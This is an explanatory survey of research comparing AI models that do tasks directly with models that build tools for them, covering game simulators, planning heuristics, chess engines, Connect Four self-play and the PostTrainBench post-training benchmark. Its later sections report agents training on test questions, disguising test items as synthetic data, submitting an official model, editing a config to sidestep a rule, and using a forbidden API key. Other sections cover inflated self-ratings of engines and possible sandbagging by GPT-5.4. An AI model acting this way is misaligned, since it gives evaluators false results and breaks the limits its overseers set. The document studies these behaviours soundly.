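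Hand of War was the exception among the ten. The simulator-based player won 68 games against Gemini and lost 118, and also lost most of its games against an opponent that moved at random. Faulty code seems to be the main reason, since 50 of the 118 losses were forfeits. In another version of the experiment, the sample games left out the hidden cards, which should have made the simulator harder to write. The player then won 95 games and lost 67, none by forfeit. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have written simpler code when it had less to reproduce.

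Some of the nine successes also involved poor tools. The gin rummy simulator failed at least a fifth of its tests even after 500 attempts, and the player using it beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited. The backgammon simulator passed 99.9% of tests on new positions, but the player using it won only 7% or 8% of games against the same search algorithm using the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither of these two kinds of player clearly beat the other in any game with no hidden information, which seems inconsistent with their own backgammon figures.

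### Checking moves, or choosing all of them in code

If illegal moves cause so many losses, a model may not need a full simulator. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by several of the same Google DeepMind researchers. In it, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a program that only checks whether a move is legal. Gemini then proposes a move and tries again if the program rejects it.

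*Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) reports that 84% of Gemini's chess moves were legal when it played unaided. One illegal move loses the game, and if errors were independent, Gemini would have about a 17% chance of making ten legal moves in a row. Gemini also wrote programs to check whether moves were legal, which took an average of 14.5 rounds of revision each. With these programs, it made only legal moves in test runs of 145 games.

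On 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker won 64.8% of its matches against the same model without one. It also won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. Some of this advantage comes from avoiding instant losses. On 16 one-player games, the checker raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote programs that chose every move in the one-player games, so no language model took part in play. These programs averaged 0.870, compared with 0.673 when the model played without a checker and 0.745 when it played with one it had written.

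The programs' score of 0.870 was also higher than the 0.844 that GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, got by playing directly with high reasoning effort. But the programs did better in only three games, worse in five and equally well in eight, and GPT-5.2 played each game just five times in this setting because of the expense. The difference in running costs is much clearer, since the GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640 in total and running the programs cost almost nothing.

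Practice may explain part of the gain from building. Gemini revised each move-choosing program about 89 times on average, and after each attempt it saw whether the program's moves were legal and what reward they had earned. The models that played directly had no comparable chance to learn from their games. A fairer test would let them practice for as long and keep notes.

Lou and colleagues didn't try to write complete players for the two-player games. A program that plays such a game has to reason about what its opponent will do, which usually requires search during play and therefore a simulator. Murphy notes that reliable simulators are hard to write for complex text games, so the best thing to build depends on the game.

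### Planning

A planning task specifies a starting state, a goal and the allowed actions, and a solution is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A model can write the sequence itself, or it can write code that helps a planner, which is a program that searches for such sequences.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had models write heuristics, functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal. The planner explores the states with the lowest estimates first. For a task about restacking blocks, DeepSeek R1 wrote a heuristic that adds 1 to the estimate for each block in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. A bad estimate can slow the search but can't make the planner accept an invalid plan, so errors in a heuristic do less damage than errors in a simulator.

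For each of eight kinds of task, each model wrote 25 heuristics, and the researchers kept the one that did best on a training set. They then tested the chosen heuristics on 720 new tasks, most of them much larger. The planner solved 120 tasks with no heuristic, 243 with a widely used general-purpose one, and 373 with DeepSeek R1's. The 25 heuristics for one kind of task cost less than a dollar. Building ability varied between models, and the planner solved only 214 tasks with heuristics from a small model trained to imitate R1. A slightly earlier paper, *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), had models write heuristics for tasks that involve numerical quantities, and these matched leading planners in many cases.

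R1 never plans by itself in these experiments, but a paper by the same researchers later that year allows a rough comparison. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks of the same eight kinds, with similar ranges of difficulty.

| Kind of task | Solved by R1 directly | Solved with R1's heuristic |
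|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 42% | 73% |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 73% | 24% |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 11% | 4% |
| Miconic (running elevators) | 60% | 100% |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 20% | 36% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22% | 33% |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 84% | 78% |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 36% | 66% |
| All | 44% | 52% |

Building scored higher than doing the task directly in five of the eight kinds of task and much lower in one, Childsnack, where plans repeat the same few steps many times. The overall gap of 8 points is small enough that differences between the two sets of tasks could help explain it. The large differences in both directions are more informative, because they mean neither score would predict the other well.

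Direct planning has also improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, given half an hour per task on a single processor, solved 234. The strongest model therefore matched the best planner by planning directly, although Corrêa and colleagues point out that it used far more computing power and energy.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares how well the same models solve problems directly and with an existing planner, using PlanBench, an older and easier benchmark. To use the planner, the models wrote a formal description of each problem, which is partly building and partly tool use. With the planner, GPT-5 mini's average success rate rose from 77% to 92%. GPT-5.4 also improved a lot, reaching 100% on three of the four sets of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97%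 either way, so it had almost no room to improve on tasks this easy.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A public argument in 2025 was about whether to test models on solving a puzzle or on writing a program that solves it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple had reasoning models write out the moves, and found that accuracy collapsed once there were enough disks. Critics replied that the models should write a program to solve the puzzle instead.

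The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If each move is written like "Move disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 1," the list for 15 disks is almost 300,000 words long. A model that got each move right with 99.9% probability, and never corrected an error, would have a 36% chance of producing a perfect list for 10 disks and practically no chance for 15.

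A program, by contrast, is equally short for any number of disks. It moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, then moves the rest on top of it. It calls itself to move the smaller stacks. The Apple researchers were testing whether a model could carry out a long procedure without a mistake, while the critics wanted to test whether it could state the procedure.

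The critics' test has its own weakness, because the program is famous. *Programming Puzzles* (2021) reports that a small version of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, wrote a working solution four years before the dispute. The model included a link to a Wikipedia page that contains a very similar program. When the researchers replaced the word "disks" in the puzzle's variable names with something less descriptive, the model seemed unable to solve the puzzle. That looks more like recall than problem solving. Lehrach and colleagues tried to rule out recall by inventing games.

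### Exact rules and quick feedback

All these tasks have exact rules, and a computer can check an answer quickly. Aguilar Martín studied what happens when the builder's rules are incomplete. He used a small board game with a tiebreak rule that decides about half of games between competent players but 2.5% of games between players that move at random. A simulator that lacked this rule could pass every test based on random games and agree with the true game in more than 98% of the positions that mattered for play. But a player that relied on this simulator scored 40.4% against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both players had the true rules.

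His formula for the expected damage from a missing rule is

damage = c · (1 − r)^N

where c is the loss in score from playing without the rule, r is the chance that a random game brings the rule into play, and N is the number of random games in the test. With r = 2.5%, five random games would miss the rule 88% of the time, and 100 games would miss it 8% of the time. Finding the gap doesn't necessarily repair it, either. The models wrote correct code for the rules in their instructions but never worked out the missing rule from examples, even examples chosen to show it. Outside games and puzzles, a builder will often have to discover the rules for itself, and these models were bad at that.

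Most of the researchers were also presenting their own building method, so they had more reason to refine it than to improve how the model did the task directly. The newest models they tested date from March 2026. Later models may have closed some of the gaps by doing the tasks better themselves, as in planning, or widened them by building better tools. In every experiment the model built ordinary code or a formal description, so none measured whether a model can train another model to do what it can't do itself.

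## Board games: playing, writing an engine, training a network

A general model can play a game itself, write a program that plays it, or train a network to play it. Chess and Connect Four provide evidence on these three approaches, but no single study covers all of them, so comparing them means combining results from different models and rating scales.

### Playing chess

Testers usually rate a language model by having it play engines of known strength. *LLM CHESS* uses Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill levels, and finds the rating R at which the model's expected score equals its actual score:

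Σ (S_i − E_i(R)) = 0

S_i is the result of game i (1, ½ or 0), and E_i(R) is the expected score in that game under the Elo formula. A model that scored 8 points in 30 games against an opponent rated 1000 would be rated about 824, with a margin of error of about ±140 points.

The highest rating in the 2025 paper *LLM CHESS* was 758, for OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort. Most models in the paper couldn't reliably beat an opponent that moved at random, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves. By July 2026, the top rating on *ChessBench* was 1149, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 had 1119.

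*ChessBench* also measures coherence, the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest player, the upper limit was 19%. Giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The report on these results, which Claude wrote, concludes that language models lose track of the board, but acknowledges that a model might track the pieces correctly and still fail to work out which moves are legal.

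Newer models do much better on a leaderboard called *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which estimates ratings on the scale of the chess site Lichess. Gemini 4 Carbon, from November 2026, has a rating of 2243, based on only 13 games (95% confidence interval 2038 to 2449). The leaderboard converts this rating to about 2132 on the international chess federation's scale, the level of a strong club player. GPT-6 Astra is at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867.

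Illegal moves have become rare. Gemini 4 Carbon's first attempt at a move was legal 99.8% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 99.5% and Claude Fable 5.2's 98.2%. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in a 40-move game would be about 8%, 18% and 52%, respectively.

Some of the apparent progress since July comes from the change of scale, because the same older models have very different ratings on the two lists:

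| Model | *ChessBench* | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* (best setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 2178 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 523 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 1148 |

No fixed correction can convert one scale into the other, because GPT-5.5 is 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first list and more than 1,600 behind on the second. Other leaderboards fall in between. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 on one of them and at 1511 on the *LLM CHESS* leaderboard. *LLM CHESS* found that results depended heavily on the format of the prompt and conversation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

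The claim that general models are weak at chess was fairly safe in mid-2026, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was already an exception on the Lichess-scale list, and it was no longer safe by November. Chess strength doesn't closely follow general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is rated 1643 on the same list, above most of the models released since.

A high rating may also come from a chess engine inside the model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a small language model connected to a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. The network evaluates the position, and the language model turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. Queen is rated 2697, and the network alone is rated 2987. Without the network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games, so a direct test of Queen would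 mostly measure the engine.

### Writing an engine

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote the 34 engines in Acher and Jézéquel's study between February and April 2026. The engines are in 17 programming languages, from Java and Rust to LaTeX, a typesetting language. Acher installed missing tools, reported errors and made requests such as "improve the Elo." An audit of 374 follow-up prompts found none that told an agent which algorithm or feature to use.

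Most of the agents used a method called *perft* to check that their engines followed the rules. The engine counts the sequences of legal moves up to a certain length, and the agent compares the totals with published ones. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three, counting each player's turn as a move. A mistake in the code for a rare rule, such as castling, makes the count wrong in positions where the rule applies.

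To measure strength, Acher and Jézéquel had the engines play five opponents with known ratings, with two minutes per side plus one second per move. About a dozen engines lost or, in some cases, won every game, so their results set only an upper or lower limit on their ratings. The researchers therefore also had the engines play one another and fitted a single statistical model to all the games. An engine that never beat the outside opponents could then get a rating from its results against engines that sometimes did.

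| Engine | Agent's own estimate | Measured rating | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java (Claude Code) | 2212 | 2096 | $2 |
| Rust, second attempt (Claude Code) | 1879 | 1989 | $103 |
| C++ (Codex) | 2087 | 1709 | $114 |
| Python (Codex) | 1800 | 1616 | $40 |
| Assembly (Codex) | 2481 | 1403 | $66 |
| COBOL (Codex) | 1600–1700 | 1365 | $474 |

The Java engine took only three prompts and was the strongest, with a margin of error of 132 points on its rating. Every engine rated above 1900 was in Java or Rust, which run fast. The fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million positions per second and the Python one about 42,000. When Codex translated the Java engine into other languages, the Rust version reached 1922 and the COBOL version only 1404, although both had the same design.

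Acher and Jézéquel say in their introduction that an engine in a mainstream language typically costs $2 to $30, but their detailed results range from $2 to $115, with a median of about $40. They estimated these costs from a fixed price per token (the unit of text that models process) rather than from actual bills. Gemini 4 Carbon costs about $0.35 per game when it plays the game itself, so a $40 engine that costs almost nothing to run would be cheaper after about 114 games.

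### Agents that misjudged their own engines

Fifteen of the agents wrote their own scripts to estimate their engine's rating, and eleven of those estimates were 200 to 1,100 points too high. The agents typically played only 10 to 30 games per opponent and gave the engines a fraction of a second per move. They also relied on a Stockfish setting that is supposed to limit its strength to a chosen rating. On the researchers' computer, Stockfish set to 2600 played at about 2150.

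Such errors can make the engine itself worse, because the agent uses its estimate to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. One C engine had a measured rating of 1415, although its agent had claimed 1997. Acher and Jézéquel restarted the work from the same code with the same model, but gave the agent two opponents with reliable ratings to test against. The engine's rating rose to 1798, at a cost of about $30. This was a single run that also included up to 30 more prompts, so the rated opponents may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a building test that stops when the agent says it is finished can underestimate what the agent could build.

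Some agents also took a shortcut by using existing chess libraries. The CSS agent's early drafts called one in Python, and a Codex agent used one in Rust for the board and the legal moves but wrote the search and evaluation code itself. Using a library is normal practice in Rust, but the researchers wanted an engine built from scratch, so they had Claude Code start again. The new engine was stronger, at 1989 compared with 1723. Another agent, working in Brainfuck, argued against letting Python make the chess decisions when the user raised the idea.

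Acher and Jézéquel checked the 29 engines in their main group for copying and classed 27 as written from scratch. The agents could still draw on published advice, however. Eleven engines skip captures that couldn't rescue a bad position, using a cutoff of 9 to 9.5 pawns. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the models had learned from the Chess Programming Wiki, which gives that value. But a queen is conventionally worth about nine pawns, so a programmer might choose a similar number without the wiki. The wiki's term for evaluating a position before trying any captures, "stand pat," is better evidence. It appears in 19 of the 26 versions the researchers could compare, across 11 languages.

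### AI-written engines in competition

Making a basic chess engine now takes very little work. According to Chess Engines Diary's *New Chess Engine Testing Policy (Starting Jan 1, 2026)* (2025), the site's testers made one with AI in under three minutes. It was weak, as were many of the new AI-generated engines, but there were now too many for the site to test them all.

The engines that drew the TCEC competition's attention are much stronger than Acher and Jézéquel's. Chessdom reported that the competition would change its rules because of them, and that the tournament director would then decide about AI-written engines, just days before Season 30. The report describes people developing these engines through repeated conversations with a model, so some of the engines' strength may come from those people's chess knowledge and testing. Acher and Jézéquel's engines are better evidence of what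 an agent can do without expert advice.

### Training a network by self-play

In April 2026, Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan tested whether agents could train a game-playing network. Each agent had three hours and one consumer graphics card to build a Connect Four player in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and a prediction of who will win. At first, both are close to guesses. The program improves on them with Monte Carlo tree search, the same method of exploring trial continuations that Lehrach and colleagues used with their simulators. At each step, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

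Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result so far of continuations that begin with the move, and P(a) is the probability the network gave it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move with a high P(a) that the search has rarely tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the search tries it more often.

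After a few hundred of these trials, the program makes a move, usually one that the search tried often. It plays whole games against itself this way and saves every position. It then trains the network to predict, for each position, how often the search tried each move and who won the game. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses, so the network improves by imitating them. The improved network then makes the next round of searches better.

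*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes self-play as a natural curriculum because the examples get harder as the player improves. It also warns that self-play needs a lot of computing power. With only three hours, an agent has to get the pipeline working early and choose a network small enough to play many games. A subtle error, such as recording a win for the wrong player, can waste the whole run.

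The finished players competed in a tournament that included a *solver*, a program that works out the result of a position when both sides play perfectly. The solver anchored the ratings, because otherwise the best player in a weak tournament could look strong. Connect Four is small enough to solve exactly, and the player who moves first can always force a win. A perfect solver therefore can't lose when it moves first, and when it moves second it loses only if every move its opponent makes preserves the forced win.

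In seven of eight trials, Claude Opus 4.7 built a player that beat the solver when moving first. No other agent did this in more than two of eight. If two agents were equally good, a gap this large or larger would occur about 4% of the time, so Opus 4.7 was probably better at this task. A player can beat the solver without mastering the game, because it only has to handle the positions that arise in the games it plays.

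An ordinary search program can solve Connect Four exactly on a desktop computer, which is easier than training a network to play it well. An agent free to choose its method should probably write a solver, so the experiment is a better test of machine-learning engineering than of how strong a Connect Four player an agent could produce. Acher and Jézéquel's agents, by contrast, could choose their own methods, and all but one appear to have written their evaluation rules by hand instead of training a network.

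### GPT-5.4's unused time

GPT-5.4 left much of its three hours unused, which raised the question of whether it was *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Stopping early would be a simple way to do that, because more self-play usually makes a player stronger and a short run leaves no sabotaged code for a tester to find.

But the unused time doesn't prove intent, because it also has innocent explanations. GPT-5.4 may have overestimated its player's strength, as many agents did with their chess engines. It may have learned in training to finish jobs quickly, or it may have been bad at judging how long a training run would take.

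One way to investigate sandbagging is to change the prompt so that the task looks less like a test. If the model then worked for longer, sandbagging would be a more likely explanation but not a certain one, because the new wording may also change the model's estimate of how much effort the user wants. Better evidence would be reasoning that includes a plan to hold back, or a much stronger player built under conditions that differ only in whether the model believes it is being tested. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.4's result is a poor guide to what it could have built in the full three hours.

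### Comparing the three routes

The strongest AI-written engine in the study had a rating of 2096, and Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated rating as a player is 2132. These numbers don't show that Gemini plays better, because the first comes from games against other engines and the second is a conversion from Lichess ratings to human tournament ratings. The simplest way to compare a model with an engine it had written would be to have them play a match.

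The closest to a fair comparison is between GPT-5.4, one of the models Codex used, and the best engine Codex wrote from scratch in an established language. GPT-5.4 is rated 1029 or 1148, depending on the leaderboard, and the engine is rated 1709, roughly 560 to 680 points higher. Some of that gap may come from differences between the rating scales, and one of the other Codex models may have written the engine. The gap is still large enough to suggest that these models can build engines that play chess better than the models do.

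Models from late 2026 have playing ratings, but Acher and Jézéquel's study includes no engines written by them. In *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) gave ten models an hour each to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. The models could run practice games and read summaries of them. Each model wrote five programs, and its score is their average, so one lucky attempt doesn't decide the result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were effectively tied for first. A score of 100 corresponds to the best program written by people, so the test has a human baseline, which an Elo rating lacks.

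Chess programs built by people are still far ahead of the engines in Acher and Jézéquel's study. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won Season 29, its twelfth title in a row. The objection that a good tool already exists therefore applies fully here. The methods for writing an engine and for self-play training are also well documented, so these experiments measure how well agents can carry out known methods. They provide little evidence about whether agents could build a tool for a task that nobody has worked out how to automate.

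## Benchmarks that ask agents to train a model

Acher and Jézéquel's agents were free to train a network for evaluating chess positions, but nearly all of them wrote the evaluation rules by hand. Most benchmarks of machine-learning engineering, by contrast, require the agent to train a model. The agent gets a computer, a deadline and usually some data, and is scored on how well its model performs.

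An early example, *MLAgentBench* (2023), has 13 tasks in which an agent develops or improves a model for a given dataset. Agents did best on old, well-known datasets and worst on recent challenges. The agents may have partly recalled published solutions, and the same doubt applies to most later benchmarks.

### Kaggle medals and expert baselines

The 75 competitions in *MLE-bench* come from Kaggle, where an organizer posts a dataset and anyone can submit predictions. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won one on the original leaderboard. In a large competition, that means finishing in about the top tenth. The best agent in the 2024 paper used OpenAI's o1-preview and won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that by 2025 agents with more advanced harnesses had won medals in up to 47%.

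The competitions in MLE-bench call for narrow tools, such as a classifier that spots melanoma in photographs of skin. The benchmark also comes close to a test of building because it requires a separate model to produce the predictions, but the testers never run that model on new cases themselves.

The human baseline is only a rough comparison. Kaggle competitors often spend weeks or months on a competition, far longer than an agent gets, but many of these competitions ended years ago and the winners published their methods. A medal therefore shows that an agent can do good applied work on a problem that people have already solved.

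METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) has only seven tasks, but METR had people do all of them. Its 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat METR's own strong solution in 24%. Whether the experts or the best agents did better depended on the time limit, so testing at only one limit could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. With two hours per task, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

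Some RE-Bench tasks produce a trained model, such as a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to answer questions, and others produce faster code. METR chose them to resemble AI research. A high score is good evidence that an agent is skilled at research engineering, compared with experts given the same amount of time. It is weaker evidence that the agent could build a narrow system for medicine or chemistry, where finding the data may be most of the work.

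### Ten hours to post-train a small model

Companies usually make a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The resulting *base model* knows a good deal, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. *Post-training* turns the base model into a useful assistant, partly by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Rank and colleagues tested whether agents can do post-training.

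In each job, the agent receives one of four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and one of seven target benchmarks. It has ten hours on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-center graphics cards, and full internet access, but no starter code or training data. At the end it submits the trained model's weights, and the testers run the model on the target benchmark. This is fully a test of building, and what the agent builds is specialized, since each model has to do well on only one benchmark. A complete evaluation takes 28 jobs, one for each pairing of base model and target.

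In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. Before training, Gemma solved none of the 20 problems Opus tried it on. Opus searched for a public dataset of coding exercises and wrote a filter to remove those containing function names from the target benchmark. It then started training on about 203,000 examples. At its current speed, the run would have taken almost 15 hours, but it timed out after nearly six.

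With four hours left, Opus cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, and this time the training finished. The trained model failed to load until Opus found a missing configuration file. The model solved 28.7% of 150 test problems, and a last round of training on 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. Opus's part of the work cost $4.62, and at the prices Rank and colleagues give for renting an H100, the whole job cost roughly $30.

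Most of what Opus did was ordinary engineering, and it did much of it well. Its worst mistake, which wasted more than half its time, was not estimating how long the first training run would take. A direct test of how well Opus writes Python would not have shown how well it did the engineering or that it would make this mistake.

### What the average score rewards

The overall score is a weighted average over the seven targets. The weight of target i is proportional to

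w_i = 1 / (official_i − base_i)

where official_i is the average score of the versions that the models' makers post-trained themselves, and base_i is the average score of the untrained models. Closing the whole gap on any target therefore adds the same amount to the total, about 6.2 points. The gap is 83.5 points wide for function calling and 27.5 for competition mathematics.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the 22 combinations of model and harness in the paper:

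| Target (scores in %) | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Makers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Grade-school arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
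| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average, but Rank and colleagues got 18.1% from the same models without any training, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt (the second column of scores). Opus's models scored 5.1 points higher than that. Function calling adds 5.5 points to the difference, and the other six targets together subtract about half a point. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since on most targets their models had to answer without examples. Still, outside function calling, ten hours of work improved the models about as much as adding examples to the prompt.

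Base models do badly here largely because they answer in the wrong format. On the science questions, which have four options each, they score 8.5%, while guessing would get 25%. The models Opus trained scored 25.5%, about the same as guessing, yet this improvement accounts for 3.8 of the 15.7 points that Opus added to the overall average. Rank and colleagues expect that reaching about 30% overall will be relatively easy, because teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers is enough. Getting from there to 50% would probably take more advanced methods.

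Epoch AI's page *PostTrainBench*, which tracks the benchmark's public leaderboard, describes the final score as a measure of broad post-training competence rather than performance on any one task. The average covers a wide range of tasks, but the best agent's whole lead over simple prompting comes from one of them, so the seven separate scores are much more informative.

The leading agents scored about the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 21.6% and GPT-5.2 averaged 21.4%, a gap smaller than the one or two points by which scores typically varied between sets of runs. Scores differed more between generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, scored 17.1%. The newest models in the paper date from early 2026, so 23.2% is probably well below what agents could score by the end of that year.

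### Narrow models that beat the official ones

In three cases, an agent trained a model to score higher than the developer's own released version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on function calling, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. In the third case, Gemma-3-4B reached 33% on the science questions, compared with 31% for Google's version.

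Function calling means turning a request into a command that software can run. Given "What's the temperature in Oslo?" and a description of a weather function, the model has to call that function with exactly the right arguments. The skill is narrow, easy to check, and has plenty of examples online. Google needed a model that could also chat, reason, write code and handle many languages, while the agent could spend all ten hours on function calling. Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, so the agents won with a tiny fraction of the computing power.

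These results support the idea that an agent can cheaply build a narrow system that beats a general one of the same size. They don't show that an agent can build something better than itself, as a weak chess player does by writing a strong chess engine. Agents work by calling tools, so GPT-5.1 Codex Max was already good at writing function calls. It reproduced that skill in a model small enough to run on a laptop, which matters to anyone worried about cheap tools spreading beyond a company's control.

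Google's version is also an odd human baseline for a narrow model. A better one would be a model trained by an engineer who had the same ten hours and graphics card, and who also cared only about function calling. The SmolLM3 result comes somewhat closer, because Hugging Face trained that model for tool use, among other things. The 2-point lead over Google's version on the science benchmark is too small to mean much, because with 448 questions, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

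Another reason for caution about the 89% is that the function-calling dataset has a part labeled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it for three of the four base models. Under the rules, a run caught using test questions gets the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a clean run, but the check can miss runs that used them.

### Training on the test

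PostTrainBench forbids agents to train on the target benchmark's questions or to submit a model that someone else has post-trained. A second agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from each run and judges whether the tested agent complied. In one round of testing, this judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents.

Some agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into their scripts and labeled them as synthetic examples. In subtler cases, an agent wrote training examples aimed at the specific questions its model had failed, or used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model and recorded this in a code comment.

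The agents are allowed to run the evaluation script as often as they like, and any engineer would look at the errors and add training data to fix them. This becomes cheating when the new examples are so close to the test questions that the model learns the answers instead of the skill, but it is hard to say exactly where that happens. A held-out set of questions would remove most of the problem, because an agent whose model had overfitted would get a low score without anyone having to judge the agent's methods.

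In another awkward case, Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3 with the wrong template. The evaluation script wraps each question in a fixed template that depends on the type of model, so Gemini changed the model's configuration file to make the script treat SmolLM3 as a different type and apply the template used in training. Gemini disclosed this in its final message. The trained model's ability was real, but Gemini had in effect got around the instruction not to change the templates.

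GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule it had earlier acknowledged. The agents had a key to OpenAI's paid service so that the script could grade open-ended answers, and they were not allowed to use it for anything else. About two and a half hours into a creative-writing job, the agent noted that it couldn't use the service to generate training data. After hours of failed training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context by then, which would mean the model did not knowingly cheat. If they are right, long tool-building tests will produce more of these violations than short tests of the task itself.

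Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be better at finding ways to cheat, but the evidence for this is weak, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

The penalty for cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. Eight of Opus's flags were on the Python benchmark, where it had only 12 runs. If the usual penalty applied to eight separate runs, the other four must have scored well above the 24.7% in the table. The published number therefore combines how well Opus trains models with how often it broke the rules. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a safety tester would want the two reported separately, because the combined score understates the ability of a model that can do the work but sometimes cheats.

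### Familiar recipes and unused time

The agents could use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When the results were poor, they adjusted the data and settings and rarely switched to another method. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per job, while GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two.

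Where good examples were scarce, some agents wrote their own. Opus 4.5 made up patients' questions about symptoms such as headaches, wrote suitable replies, and trained Gemma-3-4B on them. This is a legitimate way to build a model, and PostTrainBench allows it, but the result then depends partly on how much medicine the agent itself knows. An agent with a high direct score on health questions has an advantage in building a health model, so the two kinds of score may be more closely related here than in chess.

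Most agents also stopped long before their time ran out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex took less than an hour at its medium reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly in the Connect Four experiment. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned the experiment because agents often quit before the tenth hour. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving as its limit rose to ten hours, while Opus 4.5 gained little beyond five.

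More reasoning didn't always help. Going from medium to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8% but lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's from 19.7% to 17.2%. Rank and colleagues think the extra reasoning filled the model's context, so the harness had to compress the record of earlier work more often.

The harness made the biggest difference of all for one model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. The base models score 7.5% without any training. A tester who had tried only OpenCode would have concluded that one of the best models at post-training could hardly do it. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in both harnesses, so the same correction for a poor harness wouldn't work for every model. Most of the OpenCode figures come from single runs, but a 12-point gap is probably too large to be luck.

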